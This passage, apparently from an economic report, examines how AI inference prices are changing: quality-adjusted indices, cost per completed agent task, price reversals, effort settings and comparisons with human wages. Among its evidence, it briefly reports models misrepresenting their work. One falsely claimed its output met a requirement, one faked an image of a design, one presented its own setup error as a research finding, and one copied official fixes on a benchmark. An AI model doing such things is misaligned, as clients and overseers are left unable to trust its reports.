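Over two years, the top rate would shrink a $100 bill to 59 cents. Zhu's main hedonic rate would shrink it to $36.

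The threshold studies follow the cheapest model while a hedonic index averages over the market, but this appears to explain only part of the gap between their estimates. Although the difference doubled the rate in the three-model example, Zhu found only a modest effect when checking it on the same price data. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the log of the lowest token price fell by 0.46 a year. Among those above the 75th percentile, it fell by 0.84. The second figure is uncertain because only seven models were above that level at the start, and it ranges from 0.22 to 1.45 depending on the capability values used. Even 1.45 is less than 1.61, the log equivalent of a fivefold annual fall.

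Another difference is that Emberson and Roodman, like Gundlach and colleagues, counted the tokens each job took. For token savings to explain the whole gap between 0.84 and 2.56, the number needed per job would have to fall more than fivefold a year. That is a large drop, though a search across effort settings could find large savings. Testing this explanation would require monthly token counts. Token savings cannot fully explain the faster estimates for earlier years, because Appenzeller priced tokens alone and still found a tenfold annual fall between 2021 and 2024.

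The choice of period therefore matters too. Zhu's main series leaves out 2023 and 2024 and stops in July 2026, so it probably misses much of that summer's price cutting. Including 2024 does not make the estimated decline faster. A single regression on Zhu's data from February 2024 to July 2026 gives a fall of only 0.26 a year, with an interval that includes zero. Zhang and colleagues found a fall of 1.25 a year over nearly the same months.

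Weighting by use is a more plausible explanation for the gap between those two estimates. Zhu's index gives every listed model equal weight, but Zhang and colleagues found that the ten largest models on OpenRouter took 88% of paid revenue in a typical week. For the 56 models that Zhu could match to usage records for 2025, the quality-adjusted price fell by 1.94 a year in logs with equal weights and by 3.07 when weighted by tokens. The full panel, with a different estimator, fell at a rate of about 0.88 over roughly the same months. So even before weighting, the models people use got cheaper much faster than the full panel. The intervals for the 56-model estimates are wide, though. OpenRouter's data also leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably move to better-value models more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, who can switch by changing one line of code.

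Zhu's results range from 0.34 to 0.89 depending on the capability scale. They agree with the OECD index on some scales but don't reach the figure from Zhang and colleagues on any. Part of that remaining gap may come from the different measures of quality used in the two regressions. Zhang and colleagues' index falls if new models are faster or accept longer documents at the same price, whereas Zhu's moves only when benchmark scores improve.

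### Software in official price statistics

The United States prices consumer software with matched models. According to *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note, the Bureau of Labor Statistics follows identical products from month to month, brings in a substitute only when one disappears, and makes no hedonic adjustment for software. The Bureau of Economic Analysis uses that index in its own measure of consumer prices. Zhu notes that researchers at the Bureau of Labor Statistics have tried hedonic models for cloud computing, but only as exploratory work.

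The procedure suited software that came in numbered versions. When a new version arrived, shops discounted the old one, and the procedure used the discount to estimate the value of the improvement. A subscription that updates continuously has no old version to discount. Also, if subscribers use AI features more and the provider raises the fee to cover the extra computing, the index shows a higher price even though customers are getting more.

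The official index for software and accessories had fallen by about 5% a year for 25 years, but between November 2025 and March 2026 it rose at an annual rate of 73%. In May it was 14.5% above its level a year earlier, the fastest rise since the series began in 1977, according to the Richmond Fed. Some of the increase came from accessories such as flash drives, whose prices jumped as data centres bought up memory chips. Barbarino and colleagues attribute up to a quarter of the increase to such accessories.

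For a rough quality adjustment of the software itself, they compared successive GPT, Claude and Gemini models on 117 benchmark results and found an average improvement of 39.4% over the four months. If a quarter of that improvement reached consumer software, and the index left out the accessories, the annual rate would drop from 73% to 22%. If half did, it would drop to about 1%. The share that reached consumers is an assumption. So is treating a percentage gain in scores as the same percentage gain in quality, which relies on the kind of distance that changed when Zhu dropped six benchmarks.

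## Price per token and cost per completed task

Zhu tried to index the price of a completed task and found no clear trend. Researchers can also measure task costs directly by running models on the same tasks and adding up the charges.

### Adding up an agent's steps

An agent sends a new request at every step, so the cost of a task is the sum over all of them:

*C* = Σₖ (*p n*ₖ + *q c*ₖ + *w o*ₖ)

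Here *n*ₖ, *c*ₖ and *o*ₖ are the numbers of new input, cached input and output tokens at step *k*, and *p*, *q* and *w* are their prices. Output tokens include reasoning tokens.

Input grows quickly because each request resends the whole record so far. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files. At each step it writes 500 tokens and a tool returns another 1,500, so the record grows by 2,000. The table uses GPT-6.2 Astra's prices per million tokens: $10 to read new text and store it in the cache, $0.40 to read it again from the cache, and $40 for output.

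| | 30 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| New input tokens | 68,000 | 128,000 |
| Cached input tokens | 1,102,000 | 4,012,000 |
| Output tokens | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Cost | $1.72 | $4.08 |
| Cost without a cache | $9.96 | $34.32 |

Doubling the number of steps multiplies the cost by 2.4 with a cache and by 3.4 without one.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured how many tokens eight models used on real software faults, running each model four times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. On average, a problem took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning question about code, and 1,200 times as many as a chat about code. Input tokens made up most of the cost, even with caching.

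Cost also varied between runs of the same model on the same problem. The most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The success rate rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files.

Neither developers' time estimates nor the models' own forecasts predicted token use well. Of the problems that developers rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to predict their own token use, the predictions were systematically too low, and their correlation with actual use was 0.39 at best.

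Models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi K2.

### Cost per success

Suppose each attempt costs *C* and succeeds with probability *R*, and the buyer keeps trying until one works. The buyer always pays for the first attempt, pays for a second with probability 1 − *R*, for a third with probability (1 − *R*)², and so on. The expected spending is

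*C* (1 + (1 − *R*) + (1 − *R*)² + …) = *C* / *R*

This can reverse a ranking based on token prices, as with these two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $1 | $5 |
| Price per million output tokens | $5 | $25 |
| Input tokens per attempt | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Output tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost per attempt | 10.4 cents | 14.5 cents |
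| Success rate | 40% | 80% |
| Cost per success | 26.0 cents | 18.1 cents |

A's tokens cost a fifth as much as B's and an attempt costs 28% less, but a correct result costs 43% more.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but a model often fails repeatedly on the same problems. If it succeeds 90% of the time on half of a firm's tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, its average success rate is 50%, so the formula gives two attempts per success. But the easy tasks need 1.1 attempts on average and the hard ones need 10, so the average across all tasks is 5.6. If the model can't do the hard tasks at all, no number of retries will complete them.

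The formula also assumes that the buyer notices every failure at no cost. If a person spends a dollar's worth of time checking each attempt, the cost per success rises to $2.76 for A and $1.43 for B, and the token bill hardly matters. Having the model check its own work is risky. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort, reported that its output met a numerical requirement. The output failed the external test, which the low-effort run passed.

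When nobody checks the answers, the calculation has to include the cost of wrong ones. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) adds a price of error, *λ*, which is the amount a buyer would pay to avoid one mistake. Ignoring delays, a single attempt then has an expected cost of *C* + *λ*(1 − *R*). By this measure, B is the better buy when a mistake costs more than about 10 cents.

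On difficult mathematics problems, Zellinger and Thomson found that reasoning models were worth their higher cost once a mistake cost more than one cent. If each minute of waiting cost $10, the threshold rose to $10 per mistake. They used malpractice payouts to calculate that a mistake in medical diagnosis costs about $333, which excludes harm to the patient that does not lead to a lawsuit. They concluded that firms automating meaningful work should usually buy the most powerful model available.

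### Cost-of-pass

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) deals with repeated errors by calculating *C* / *R* separately for each problem. The result, called the cost-of-pass, is infinite for a problem that the model never solves. The frontier cost-of-pass is the lowest figure among all available models and a human expert, whom the paper assumes to be almost always right. The expert's fee applies wherever no model can solve the problem for less, so the frontier stays finite. The paper then averages the frontier cost-of-pass over the problems in a benchmark.

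A buyer with one model and an expert to fall back on would pay an average of $15.33 per problem from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, $14.01 with GPT-4o and $2.03 with the reasoning model o3-mini. For two-digit addition, Llama was the cheapest, at about a twentieth of o3-mini's cost. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the frontier cost-of-pass (the lowest expected cost of a correct answer) for complex quantitative problems halved every few months. Asking a model several times and taking the majority answer, or asking it to revise its work, rarely improved results enough to justify the extra tokens. Cost-of-pass depends on someone being able to recognise the correct answer.

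*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) gives more recent figures, based on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 at 2.5 cents per correct answer, and Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents each. Terra is much cheaper per correct answer, but Fable is the better buy if the price of error is more than about $2.90 per wrong answer. That threshold is rough, because 30 problems are too few to establish that Fable is more accurate.

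### When the lower list price means the higher bill

In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the list prices of AI models with the cost of running those models. They tested eight models on nine datasets, with 11,872 questions in total, and defined list price as the sum of a model's input and output rates. Ranking the models by output rate alone gives the same order apart from one tie. In 55 of the 252 pairwise comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to run. The share ranged from 10.7% on open-ended chat to 32.1% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

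In the largest reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 to run on MMLU-Pro ($219.47 against $7.84), although its list price was lower ($3.50 against $6.00). Haiku ran without extended reasoning, so the comparison partly reflects a setting the buyer controls. Among models with reasoning switched on, the gap still reached almost ninefold. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $366.68 and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $41.23, although Gemini's list price was less than half of Opus's.

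Reasoning tokens explain most of the reversals. On one lottery problem, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both gave the right answer, but GPT-5.2 generated 1,023 tokens and Gemini generated 12,335, which made Gemini's answer 2.5 times as expensive. When Chen and colleagues recalculated all the costs without reasoning tokens, the number of reversals fell by 70%. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts reasoning at 94.7% of the cost of generated text in the median run with reasoning switched on.

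The amount of reasoning varies even when the same model answers the same question. Chen and colleagues gave three models the same mathematics problems six times. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and in one case 9.7 times as many. A forecast based on the question alone therefore cannot predict exactly how many tokens a run will use.

In a May 2026 revision covering twelve tasks, including agentic ones, Chen and colleagues found reversals in 32% of comparisons. Cost depended on the number of steps as well as the length of the reasoning, since one model could take ten times as many turns as another on the same task. Both versions compare bills regardless of whether the answers were right, so a model that costs more than its list price suggests may still be cheaper per successful task.

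A new release can also have a lower price per token but cost more to use. Google priced Gemini 3.5 Flash at $1.50 per million input tokens and $9 per million output tokens, a quarter less than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the news site The Decoder reported that it cost 75% more in total in Artificial Analysis's tests because it used many more tokens on agent tasks.

### Paying for more effort

*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) tested Kimi K3 at four effort settings on the same agent tasks, including customer service and software repair. Raising effort from low to high increased the success rate from 69.7% to 78.4% and used 0.99 million more tokens. The maximum setting used another 0.80 million without a measurable gain. Of those 0.80 million tokens, 81% went to tasks whose outcome did not change, and only 12% went to tasks that the model had failed at high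 effort but solved at maximum.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models and separately analyzed the tasks that each model solved at every effort setting, where extra effort could not have improved the result. On SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software-repair tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on such tasks rose from $0.27 to $1.24 as effort increased. Requests per task rose from 14.7 to 28.4, so the model reread a longer record more often. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

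Turning reasoning off can also raise the cost of a task. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 requests without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. It cost 4.58 times as much without reasoning, because the additional input cost more than was saved on reasoning tokens.

Some of the apparent benefit of effort came from copying. The original SWE-Bench Pro leaves in place each project's history, which can contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A firm whose bugs have no published fix would get less for its money than the original benchmark suggests.

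Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort setting and raising it only when a check shows that the attempt failed. This approach did at least as well as always using the top setting and cost less for most of the closed models. The saving depends on having a reliable check.

Starting with a cheaper option does not always save money, though. With the two invented models, trying A once and then using B if it fails costs 10.4 + 0.6 × 18.1, or 21.3 cents, whereas using B from the start costs 18.1 cents. If the attempts are independent, trying the cheaper option first saves money only when its cost per success is lower than the next option's.

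### Fewer tokens for the same result

Epoch AI compared two models that each scored about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high effort. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at low effort. GPT-5.2's price per token was roughly three times as high, but it used less than an eighth as many tokens, so the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year.

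The most recent measurements show how much the cost of similar performance varies. Artificial Analysis (2026) published these costs per task in October for version 5 of its composite Intelligence Index:

| Model | Effort | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 35 | $0.98 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Maximum | 55 | $1.27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 57 | $6.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 58 | $10.04 |

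Going from a score of 55 to 58 multiplies the cost by eight. GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort cost about 30 cents more per task than Opus 5.5 at low effort and scored 20 points higher. Dividing the cost by the index score would not give a cost per success, because the score combines different kinds of results and is not a success rate.

Three weeks later, GPT-6.2 Sol had become the cheapest way to score 57. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it matched GPT-6 Astra's score at roughly 94 cents per task, about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's cost. Its tokens cost a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra's, so the lower token price accounts for most of the saving. But on a separate index of coding agents, GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points below GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the same token prices.

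Costs per task are comparable only when the tasks stay the same. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* page lists a cost of $1.67 per task on an earlier version of the index. The later version has different tasks, and the same model costs nearly four times as much per task at the same token prices.

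## The rising cost of the best performance, and how AI costs compare with wages

The best score on a test can become more expensive every year even though every score that models have already reached becomes cheaper. Suppose the price of a token falls tenfold each year, and each ten-point gain on some test takes 100 times as many tokens. The cost of one question then changes like this:

| Year | Score of 60 | Score of 70 | Score of 80 |
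|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | no model | no model |
| 2 | $0.10 | $10 | no model |
| 3 | $0.01 | $1 | $100 |

The cost in each column falls tenfold a year, but the cost of the best available score rises from $1 to $10 to $100, because each year's best score takes 100 times as many tokens at a tenth of the price per token. Gundlach and colleagues use the same two factors, token use and token price, to explain how both trends can hold at once.

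METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, sees some reason to believe that new models help most at high levels of spending, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached on any budget (METR, 2026).

### Frontier costs in 2024 and 2025

The cost of running the best-scoring model on GPQA Diamond, AIME and SWE-bench Verified rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Gundlach and colleagues. They attribute the rise to larger models and longer reasoning. Only seven models set records on GPQA Diamond in that time, and only five on each of the other tests, so the growth rates are rough.

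They also estimated how much of the progress in scores went together with higher spending. They fitted this equation twice, with and without the cost term:

ln(*Y* / (1 − *Y*)) = *α* + *βt* + *γ* ln(cost)

As before, *Y* is the score and *t* is the time in years. If adding the cost term makes *β* smaller, part of the apparent progress came with higher costs.

| Test and sample | Data points | *β* without cost | *β* with cost |
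|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, cost-performance frontier | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| GPQA Diamond, record-setting models | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SWE-bench Verified, cost-performance frontier | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| SWE-bench Verified, record-setting models | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| AIME, cost-performance frontier | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| AIME, record-setting models | 5 | 2.50 | 3.30 |

The first row is the basis for the paper's statement that roughly half of the progress on GPQA Diamond is associated with higher inference prices. A score of 50% would rise to 79% in a year with a coefficient of 1.30, and to 66% with a coefficient of 0.68.

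The "half" describes only cost-efficient models on one exam. For the record-setting models in the second row, allowing for cost changes nothing, though seven points are too few to settle the matter. The last row shows how unreliable such small samples are, since it implies that the AIME records would have risen faster if the models had not become more expensive. Even for the cost-efficient models, the "half" is a correlation, because the more expensive models may also have been better for other reasons.

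Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and coding depended less on spending because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, improved those skills without directly raising inference costs. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued nearly the opposite, that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs well, and buyers pay for those outputs on every request.

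A newer flagship can also cost more without scoring higher. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both score 61 on Artificial Analysis' general index. Astra used fewer tokens but still cost more because its prices were higher.

### Three generations of ARC-AGI

The best-known example of an expensive record score is from December 2024, when OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests in which the solver has to work out unfamiliar rules from very little information.

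That price is out of date. The *Results* scoreboard from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the original puzzles in November 2026, level with models from Google and Anthropic. The much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna had reached 90.7% by the end of July. If Luna wrote a million output tokens on a single puzzle, they would cost $1.20 at its August price. At that rate, $3,000 would buy 2.5 billion tokens.

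*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in a 2025 competition scored 24% on the second version of the test, at $0.20 per task. GPT-6.2 has since reached 95.8%.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles of earlier versions with small games whose rules and goals the player must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the score and total cost for runs in September 2026. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other setup uses OpenAI's tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

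| Effort | Standard setup | With OpenAI's tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The maximum setting was the cheapest in both columns, probably because a model that learns a game sooner needs fewer turns to finish it. The best score also cost less than any run in the standard setup. So a higher score does not always cost more, and the cost in one setup may be a poor guide to the cost in another.

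ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. A completed game therefore cost about $17.78 if every attempt succeeded. At that rate, ARC Prize could have paid people to complete about 975 games for the price of Astra's cheapest run. However, at maximum effort with OpenAI's tools, Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels.

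### Ord's hourly cost

Puzzle test results are weak evidence about the labour market, so Ord looked for a comparison with wages in METR's data on longer tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For each model, it then fits a curve relating the chance of success on a task to the time people need for it. The model's 50% time horizon is the human task time at which the curve crosses 50%.

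A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the model may finish them in minutes. Its chance of solving a particular two-hour task may be well above or below 50%. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so an employee who already knew the code would often be faster. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

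Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) defines a model's hourly cost as the cost of having it do a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. If a model has a two-hour horizon and a task of that length costs $20, its hourly cost is $10. The hourly cost stays the same if horizons and task costs both triple every year, but if task costs grow faster than horizons, it rises, and the newest models become less competitive with people on cost even as they become more capable.

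Ord took the figures from a METR chart that plots time horizon against spending. The line for humans is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' curves climb steeply at first and then flatten, so each model has a point where its hourly cost is lowest, and beyond that point each extra hour of horizon costs more.

The models' lowest costs ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for o3, compared with about $120 an hour for a software engineer. The models cost far more near the limits of their ability. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. These figures are for attempts that fail half the time, so if failures cost as much as successes, the cost per success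 is double.

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord called moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. Ord expected practical uses of agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend as a result. But the chart covered few models, and METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models from the prices of the older o1. Ord thought these estimates, which cover the two most expensive models, might be several times too high.

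### How long a high launch cost lasts

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the high costs are temporary. All the models in Ord's comparison were state of the art when they came out, so it could not show how the cost of a given ability changes after that. Epoch AI estimated that this cost falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. If rebuilding the web interface of a complex economic model cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, the faster rate would bring the cost down to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

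This is a strong reply to Ord's most extreme figure. o3's $350 an hour would drop below the engineer's $120 in eight months if prices fell fivefold a year, and in under six months if they fell tenfold. Epoch AI adds that the decline could slow, because very small models may never make good general agents and heavily distilled ones tend to be brittle.

However, a falling price for old abilities does not by itself stop the gap from widening. Suppose the hourly cost of new models at launch rises by a factor *g* each year, and the cost of a fixed ability falls by a factor *f*. The wait before the newest ability becomes affordable then grows by ln(*g*) / ln(*f*) years for each year of progress at the frontier. If launch costs triple and old abilities become five times cheaper each year, the wait grows by about eight months every year. Ord's claim that the gap is widening and Epoch AI's claim that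 each particular ability becomes cheap would then both be correct. The wait stays constant only if *g* is 1, meaning that launch costs rise at the same rate as human costs.

### What individual runs cost

Another critic of Ord tested this using METR's records of individual runs, comparing the cost of running each model on a task with the cost of paying a person to do it. On tasks close to each model's 50% time horizon, the median successful run by current frontier models cost about 3% as much as paying a person, and the ratio did not rise from one generation of models to the next.

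The critic then estimated how fast horizons would have grown if buyers had refused to spend more than a set share of the human cost. The capped horizon is the task length at which the model's chance of success, multiplied by the chance that a successful run stays under the cap, equals 50%. With a cap of one thirty-second of the human cost, or $3.75 an hour for an engineer who costs $120 an hour, horizons since 2024 still doubled about every three months, almost exactly as fast as without a cap.

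The gap between these figures and Ord's comes mostly from the METR chart, which applies the same spending limit to every task and counts unfinished runs as failures. GPT-5 needs a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon of one to two hours, because its successes on much longer tasks help raise the fitted curve. But its median successful run on tasks of that length cost $1.29. Dividing the limit by the horizon treats the maximum cost as the typical cost. On METR's newer data, the critic found that this overstated the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

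The critic's 3% is biased in the opposite direction because it counts only successes, and models tend to succeed on tasks that need fewer tokens. Failed attempts by some reasoning models, including o1 and o3, were expensive. With a success rate of one half, a buyer pays for one failure per success on average. If a failure cost ten times as much as a success, the total would still be only 33% of the human cost. Retries would not help with the third of tasks that a model never solves.

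Gundlach and colleagues' data are partly consistent with this. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and on SWE-bench Verified progress slowed only a little when they held cost constant. But GPQA Diamond questions do not get longer from year to year, so longer tasks cannot explain why the best scores there became more expensive. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (February 2026) separates the cost of doing larger tasks from the cost of using more compute on the same task. A larger task costs more to run, but a person would also charge more for it, so the model does not necessarily become less competitive on cost. The post suggests that most of the progress in 2025 probably came from models doing larger tasks. Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad was a likely exception, since it probably depended on spending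 much more relative to human cost.

Growth rates alone don't show whether the hourly cost is rising or falling. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's 2026 update, puts the growth in horizons at about tenfold a year. If frontier task costs also grew 3- to 18-fold a year on METR's tasks, the yearly change in hourly cost could have been anywhere from a 70% fall to an 80% rise. Records of individual runs are better evidence, and they support Ord's critics on software tasks that have a clear end.

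### Jobs with no finish line

Diminishing returns matter more on tasks that can always be improved further. METR (2026) tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. Two frequent contributors told METR how long their improvements took. Based on their answers, each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, though METR calls the estimate highly uncertain.

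METR then let agents work on a version from March 2026 that people had already improved 78 times. It looked for the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, people achieve more improvement than agents for the same money.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Estimated horizons across all the agents ranged from $0 to about $3,000, an amount that buys a 1.2% gain at the human rate. On this problem, agents were good value only for the first small gains, much as Ord's curves would suggest.

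Computing time for experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so even free inference would have saved at most 30% on those runs. METR thinks a better setup would have wasted fewer experiments but probably would not have raised the agents' largest speed-up.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index compares AI agents with people on work that clients paid for, including product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it covers 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives a median of 11.5 hours of professional work per project and a mean of 28.9. The average project cost about $600, or a little over $20 an hour. An AI agent has to be much cheaper to compete with these freelancers than with METR's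 engineers, who cost $120 to $150 an hour.

Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index* reports that an agent's run cost an average of $2.34 per project in the original 2025 test. That was less than 0.5% of the human price, but the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of projects.

By July 2026, both the success rate and the budgets had risen sharply. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional's work on 15.8% of projects. Each agent had up to 24 hours, professional software and a second agent to criticise its drafts. The spending cap was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others.

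Suppose a client lets the agent try first and hires the freelancer whenever the result is unacceptable. If an attempt costs *A*, checking it costs *K*, the freelancer charges *H* and the agent succeeds with probability *R*, the expected bill is

*A* + *K* + (1 − *R*)*H*

This is less than *H* only when *A* + *K* is less than *RH*. The table uses the average price of $600 for *H*.

| Model | Success rate | Most the client can spend on attempt and checking | Spending cap |
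|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |

If every run had reached the spending cap, none of the three would have saved the client money, even if checking the work cost nothing. Most runs stopped before the cap, so actual spending was lower. If Fable 5 averaged $60 a project, the client would save money as long as checking cost less than $35, or about an hour and a half of work at the freelancers' rate.

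The calculation also assumes that agents succeed equally often on cheap and expensive projects, which was not true in 2025. The leading agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects but would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 on offer, or 1.2%. If the same pattern held for Fable 5, its $95 would fall to about $45. The pattern may no longer hold, because the Center for AI Safety found that newer models' success rates did not fall on projects that took people longer. This finding also makes Ord's hourly cost hard to use here, since a time horizon has no clear meaning when longer tasks are no harder for the model.

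### Checking and repair

Clients cannot simply have another AI check the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models. The judge approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, whereas human judges accepted 6.25%. A client who trusted the automated judge would have paid for faulty work in at least 65% of the approved projects. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and a judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model.

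A failed AI draft has some value if a person can repair it. In a hypothetical example, a person charges $480 for a job that takes eight hours at $60 an hour. An AI attempt costs $20, and checking it takes an hour. If the attempt fails, the client can pay a person either to do the whole job from scratch or to spend four hours repairing the draft.

| Success rate | Start again after failure | Repair after failure | Start again, with free tokens |
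|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $512 | $296 | $492 |
| 50% | $320 | $200 | $300 |
| 80% | $176 | $128 | $156 |

A client who starts again after each failure breaks even at a success rate of 16.7%. Free tokens would lower that only to 12.5%, whereas halving checking time would lower it to 10.4%. The figures in the repair column depend entirely on how useful the failed drafts are. The client is better off discarding a draft that would take more than eight hours to fix.

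In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) show how much correction the work of good models still needs. They gave models tasks that Epoch AI staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but if a person had submitted the work, the reviewers would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task. Meeting the other 35% may take more than 35% of the time, since models seem to do best on the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models, an error that only someone who understood the experiment would notice.

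For one simple task, making a basic chart, Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable result on the first attempt. Hong and colleagues dropped the task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates it in its daily work.

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, comes closest to a full comparison with wages. Its cost measures include running the model, expert review and any human rework, as METR notes. But OpenAI published no GDPval result for its flagship GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). Brand and Burnham caution in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained. An employee often has to find out what the task is first, and neither the AI cost nor the wage cost includes that time.

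Company spending data suggest much larger savings. Ramp (2026), which sells corporate cards and expense software, looked at firms that had spent the most on freelancers before ChatGPT's release. For every dollar these firms cut from freelance spending, they spent about 3 cents on AI. Firms that relied moderately on freelancers spent 30 cents. These figures measure changes in budgets rather than the cost of getting the same work done. They leave out the time employees spend instructing the AI and correcting its work, and some firms may have cut freelancers for other reasons.

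## Chips, serving software and speed

A provider's cost per token is the hourly cost of its chips divided by the number of tokens they process in an hour:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of one chip × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × tokens per second per chip)

The research firm SemiAnalysis runs an open benchmark, InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX), that measures how many tokens different chips process and combines this with estimates of what the chips cost to own and run. Its *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* covers an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, which costs 6.5 cents per million tokens to run on Nvidia's GB300 chips with about 1,000 simultaneous requests. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a GB300 at $2.31 an hour for a large cloud company, so each chip must process about 35.5 million tokens an hour, or 9,900 a second.

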